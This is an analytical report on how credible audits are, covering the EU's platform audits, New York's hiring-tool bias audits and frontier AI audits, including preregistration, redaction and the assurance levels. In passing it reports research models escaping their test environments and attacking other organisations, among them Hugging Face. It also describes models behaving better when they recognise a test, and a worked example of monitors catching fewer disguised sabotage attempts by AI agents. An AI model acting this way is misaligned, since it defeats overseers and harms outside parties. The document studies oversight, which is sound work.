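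The auditors withheld conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating, arguing that it might hold evidence they had not seen. An industry group to which EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Article 37 lets an auditor explain why it could not reach an opinion, but EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. EY could therefore have given a conclusion based on the evidence it had and warned that the Commission might know more. Withholding conclusions on these matters leaves the public without an audit where it most needs one.

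Auditors also tended to use the platform's own standards. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. For example, the law requires Facebook to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, and Facebook defined this as within 72 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

The Commission is partly to blame, because its regulation requires auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks that platforms supply. Auditors may comment on a benchmark, but a platform that meets its own weak benchmark can still pass. Publishing these definitions is still useful, because a regulator or journalist can now question whether a benchmark such as 72 hours is good enough.

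The audits were weakest on algorithms. The law requires platforms to consider how their recommendation systems contribute to systemic risks, but EY's report on YouTube said it gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of such systems. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in other audits. Under the delegated regulation, an auditor must always analyse the algorithms but must test them only if it has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary. Like the European court's ruling on PIP's auditor, this rule does not require closer checks when the auditor sees no reason for them.

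*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors mostly used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. These can confirm that a control exists, but they may miss errors in a platform's description of its algorithm that testing with an account could reveal. The paper cites research on TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok told these accounts that it had chosen 34% of their videos because they had "commented on similar videos".

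Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. These tests don't need the platform's help, so the platform wouldn't choose which evidence the auditor sees. The results can depend on details such as session length, so auditors would have to agree on these before comparing platforms.

Vague legal duties also made passing results hard to compare. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how eight platforms handled the duty to let influencers label their advertising. All eight passed, although their auditors had interpreted the duty differently and checked compliance with varying rigour.

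### How X replaced a critical auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, went against the industry group's advice by judging X's risk management while the Commission was investigating it. FTI was the only first-round auditor to find a platform in breach of its risk management duties. It reported that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and use of data contributed to risks. X said that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed but failed to produce it.

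X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk management, which the law permits if a platform gives reasons. X cited the Commission's investigation and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation, and KPMG found no negative conclusion on any single obligation in BDO's report.

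This doesn't show that X chose BDO for its leniency, because companies change auditors for many reasons, including price. X may also have fixed some of its problems. But changing auditors removed a critical opinion from the newest report, and no DSA rule required X to explain the switch or get anyone's approval. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for standard terms of engagement would not have prevented this either. It might not have happened if platforms had to keep an auditor for a fixed term or get the Commission's consent to dismiss it early.

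FTI's later work shows that a critical auditor can keep a client. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the third round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument, but its audits did not change Pornhub's policy. Only the Commission can fine a platform, and its first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for transparency breaches it had investigated itself.

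### New York's missing audits

In New York, the main problem has been that audits are hard to find. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about six months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later searched for every public audit and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

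These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software meets that description. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which from the employer's website. An employer whose audit shows a large disparity also has a reason not to publish it, since the figures could prompt a discrimination lawsuit.

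The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller also said the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

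If all 17 cases were real violations, the city detected about 6% of them. Each fine is small, at most $1,500, but every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so the total could deter an employer that expected to be caught. Stricter rules on who may audit a hiring tool would have changed little for the employers that posted no audit. New York could make evasion easier to detect by requiring every large employer to file a short statement naming its hiring software and, if it has no audit, explaining why. A false statement would then be a violation that the city could prove without first discovering the tool.

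## Trusting the auditor or checking the evidence

Readers of a New York bias audit can see how often the software favours each group and judge whether the gap is acceptable. Readers of frontier AI audits seldom get that much information. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. Accountability and separation give outsiders reasons to believe an auditor about things they cannot see. Outsiders also have reason to believe an auditor when they, or a second auditor, can check the evidence.

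### Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence

Cotra made the case for this in September 2026, while AI companies were discussing how outsiders might verify promises to slow development. Her subject is loss of control, the risk that people become unable to correct or stop AI systems. Her argument has four steps:

1. The science of loss-of-control risk is immature.
2. There are therefore no settled standards to audit against.
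3. An auditor's verdict on this risk therefore depends heavily on her own judgment of ambiguous evidence.
4. Outsiders cannot assess that judgment without seeing the evidence, so a private verdict deserves less weight than published evidence.

The claim that the science is immature is well supported. Companies report their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but Cotra points out that training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Apollo Research (2026) describes how a model that can tell a test from real use may behave more safely during the test. A good score could then mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. Cotra adds that even forecasts a few months ahead are unreliable, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster.

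Standards also give auditors too little guidance where they need it most. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for third-party evaluators, mainly covers automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of how a model is likely to behave, adversarial testing and the interpretation of results, so it is little help to an auditor checking whether a model would resist being shut down, rather than whether it could. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* found that most of the AI audits it reviewed had no outside auditor and resembled evaluations more than formal audits.

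Cotra concludes that outside investigators should spend less effort verifying companies' vague claims and more producing new evidence. They would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, looking for creative ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions.

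She expects publication to have several benefits. Developers could copy each other's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public documents that are often too vague to follow. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a disaster but gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. Publication would also expose weak evaluators, making it harder for companies to get away with using friendly ones. This last benefit is the most relevant to credibility, because a reader who can follow the reasoning may spot a mistake caused by bias, haste or ignorance without knowing the evaluator's motives.

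The final step of the argument is the most open to dispute. If the science is immature, outsiders may misread the published evidence too. Cotra would presumably reply that many readers with different interests will catch more mistakes than one team, which seems right. But the step is weak for plain questions of fact. If a developer promised to run a certain test before release, a competent auditor can check the records, and readers lose little by taking the auditor's word for it. They need the evidence much more when the auditor concludes that a risk is "low".

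### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised outside evaluators. When companies announce desks and laptops for evaluators, it is easy to mistake access for evidence. An evaluator could read internal messages for three months and come away with only an impression. Others can use it as evidence only if she records what she examined, what she found and how she reached her conclusion.

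An audit's credibility also depends on where its evidence came from. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had access to the model for ten working days, which it used to run a few tests of its own. Most of the evidence therefore came from the developer. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this, so readers can give the result less weight accordingly.

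### The case for keeping some evidence private

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust in frontier AI, because many important details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. Anthropic gives the same reason for letting evaluators read material it will not publish.

Some of the secrecy protects the public. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, recommends as much transparency as possible, but with exceptions. Evaluators should withhold test materials that explain how to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and enough of their test questions to keep future models from being trained on them. They can still describe how they built and checked the secret questions, and perhaps publish invented examples.

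The need for expert interpretation is a weaker reason for secrecy. A patient needs a radiologist to read a scan, but she can take it to another radiologist for a second opinion. Capable AI researchers outside the developer and the audit team could also interpret the evidence if they had it.

Cotra accepts that auditors cannot publish everything. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it published an appendix on its methods but not its code or prompts. She still believes a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much an auditor can withhold before readers have to rely on the auditor's judgment. Several practices reduce that reliance without full publication.

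### Fixing the test in advance

An auditor preregisters a test by recording, before she sees any results, what she will measure, how, and what result would count as a failure. Readers can then compare her report with the plan and see whether she changed the pass mark. Brundage and colleagues recommend the practice, and *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for it.

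The plan can stay secret until the test is over. The auditor first publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the plan's text, which would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single word. When she releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text is the original.

A matching hash does not show that there was only one plan. Suppose an auditor registers 20 tests, each with a 5% chance of clearing a faulty system by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one clears it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and she could publish only that one. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking whether AI research agents have really improved on earlier work, counts every test started, even an unfinished one, against a fixed allowance for error. If 20 tests share a 5% allowance equally, each can have only a 0.25% chance of a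 false pass.

Under this protocol, evaluators also fix the model, tools, budget, stopping rule and statistical method before the run, and the agent must choose its final answer before anyone reveals the scores. The agent must beat the earlier work by a margin the evaluators set in advance, even at the low end of the confidence interval. If the required margin is 5 points and the measured gain is 8 points, with a low end of 3, the agent fails.

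Few evaluators seem to preregister their tests. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims* reports that a project called Evaluation Cards looked for a preregistration entry for 635 benchmarks and found none. That result is striking, although the report comes from someone seeking money for a preregistration tool, and a missing entry does not prove that no plan existed. Preregistration suits some work better than others. An auditor can fix in advance how she will test whether a filter blocks 95% of known attacks, but not how she will look for a fault that nobody has imagined. Brundage and colleagues want to keep room for such open-ended testing, which a report can label as exploratory.

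### Saying what is missing, and who may see it

Auditors who cannot publish some of their evidence can at least disclose that it is missing and whether it mattered, as METR did in its November assessment of Anthropic. In its spring report on four developers, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

Outsiders can learn from such a statement which conclusions they could check and which they must take on trust, though they still cannot check the hidden evidence. An auditor who makes a false statement also risks being caught, because anyone who later reads the full report can tell whether the statement was true. However, METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

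Regulators can be given audit material that is withheld from the public. Brundage and colleagues propose that the developer's board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. ISED similarly separates what evaluators tell the public from what they tell trusted bodies such as governments. Outsiders then rely on the regulator as well as the auditor, which helps if the regulator is skilled enough to challenge the auditor and willing to do so.

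Public bodies may have little access to the evidence behind an audit, as a British parliamentary committee found in late 2026. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She repeated Anthropic's concern about helping competitors and called the difficulty of verifying METR's work a trade-off the company was still assessing.

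Anthropic's reason is a good one for keeping the evidence from its rivals, but a less persuasive one for withholding it from a public body that can keep it confidential. A parliamentary committee may not be the best recipient, since it publishes much of its correspondence, including this letter. However, Anthropic did not offer to show the evidence to a more discreet body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, with which it already works.

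### Repeating the audit

A second auditor with equal access can check the first one's work without making anything public. She can rerun the tests to check whether the evidence is accurate, as engineering colleges did for pollution readings in Gujarat, or she can draw her own conclusion from the first auditor's evidence to check the judgment. Reanalyzing existing evidence is much cheaper, and where the science is immature it may be more informative, because it shows how much the verdict depends on who wrote it.

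Developers have made few promises to allow either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy 25% for replication by outsiders. The company said it would "work with" third parties to test safeguards if it considered this necessary, but did not explicitly commit to having any of its evaluations repeated.

Secure enclaves could reduce the risk of leaks. An enclave is a protected area of a computer where an auditor can analyse confidential material without being able to copy it, and without the developer seeing her tests. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds that the secure arrangements in use fall short of what is already possible.

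If several auditors judge the same evidence, an overseer can publish how often they agree. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched in 60% of 30 cases and were within one point of each other in 96.7%. Two people choosing scores at random would come within one point 62.5% of the time, so much of the second figure could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.58 or 0.73 here, depending on how heavily the calculation penalised large differences.

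The assessors disagreed mostly about controls that a document described but that left nothing separate to inspect, such as a security scan that the company did not enforce automatically. This is discouraging for frontier AI, where much of a developer's safety case may consist of description. A possible remedy is to ask developers for records that an auditor can inspect.

Auditors who agree closely may still be wrong, because they may share a blind spot. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine AI judges, built on models from seven families, whose verdicts were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Under a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so nine judges are equivalent to two when ρ is about 0.44. Human auditors from the same small field may also make correlated errors, so an overseer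 should sometimes give them cases with known faults and count how many they find.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much a second auditor could check depends on how deeply the first one investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor must trust the developer's claims.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
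|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months and reads selected documents | Most of what the developer says about its systems and practices | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the developer's tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff | That the sampled areas are typical and the developer is not actively deceiving her | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
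| AAL-3, high | Has full access for several years and can examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Joins other independent teams in continuous checks, including surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit can reveal a dangerous ability that shows up in ordinary tests, but not deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, the auditor can also catch sloppy work and selective reporting of good results, but could still miss a secret training run. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for parties that assume the developer will cheat if it can, such as governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty.

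Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Their dates for those levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 looks like AAL-1, because it relied mostly on Anthropic's information. METR's November assessment only partly fits AAL-2. It used internal records and interviews, as that level requires, but METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

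These levels measure how much the auditor relies on the developer, not how much readers must rely on the auditor. Readers could at least check the reasoning of an AAL-1 audit with published results, while an AAL-4 audit that ended in a one-line public statement would leave them with nothing to check.

### One finding published in three ways

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring system catches at least 80% of attempts by its AI agents to sabotage its code. An auditor stages 100 attempts, and the system catches 83.

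She could publish only the verdict that the monitoring system is adequate. Readers would not know what she counted as adequate, how many attempts she staged or whether the attempts were hard to catch. They could judge the verdict only by what they know of her, including her record and her ties to the developer.

She could add a table of the evidence she withheld.

| Evidence | Status | Importance to the verdict |
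|---|---|---|
| Number of staged attempts | Published: 100 | High |
| Share caught, in total and by type of attempt | Removed at the developer's request | High |
| Text of the attempts | Withheld by the auditor, so that future models cannot train on it | High |
| Interviews with monitoring staff | Summarised | Low |

Readers would now know that she ran a test of reasonable size and that the developer had removed the main result. They still could not tell whether the system caught 83 attempts or 99. But a journalist could ask why a percentage needs to be secret, and a regulator would know which result to demand.

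Finally, she could publish the results and her scoring rules while keeping the text of the attempts private. ISED uses the same score, 83 out of 100, in an example of why evaluators should report uncertainty, and gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Because the low end is below 80%, the test does not firmly establish the developer's claim. Suppose the data also show that the system caught 58 of 60 crude attempts but only 25 of 40 disguised ones. A reader who expects four in five real attempts to be disguised can calculate that the system would catch about 69% of all real attempts. That reader can then reject the verdict without questioning the auditor's honesty or skill.

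Real data can also support this kind of disagreement. In November, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Readers can weigh these explanations for themselves because METR was able to publish both estimates.
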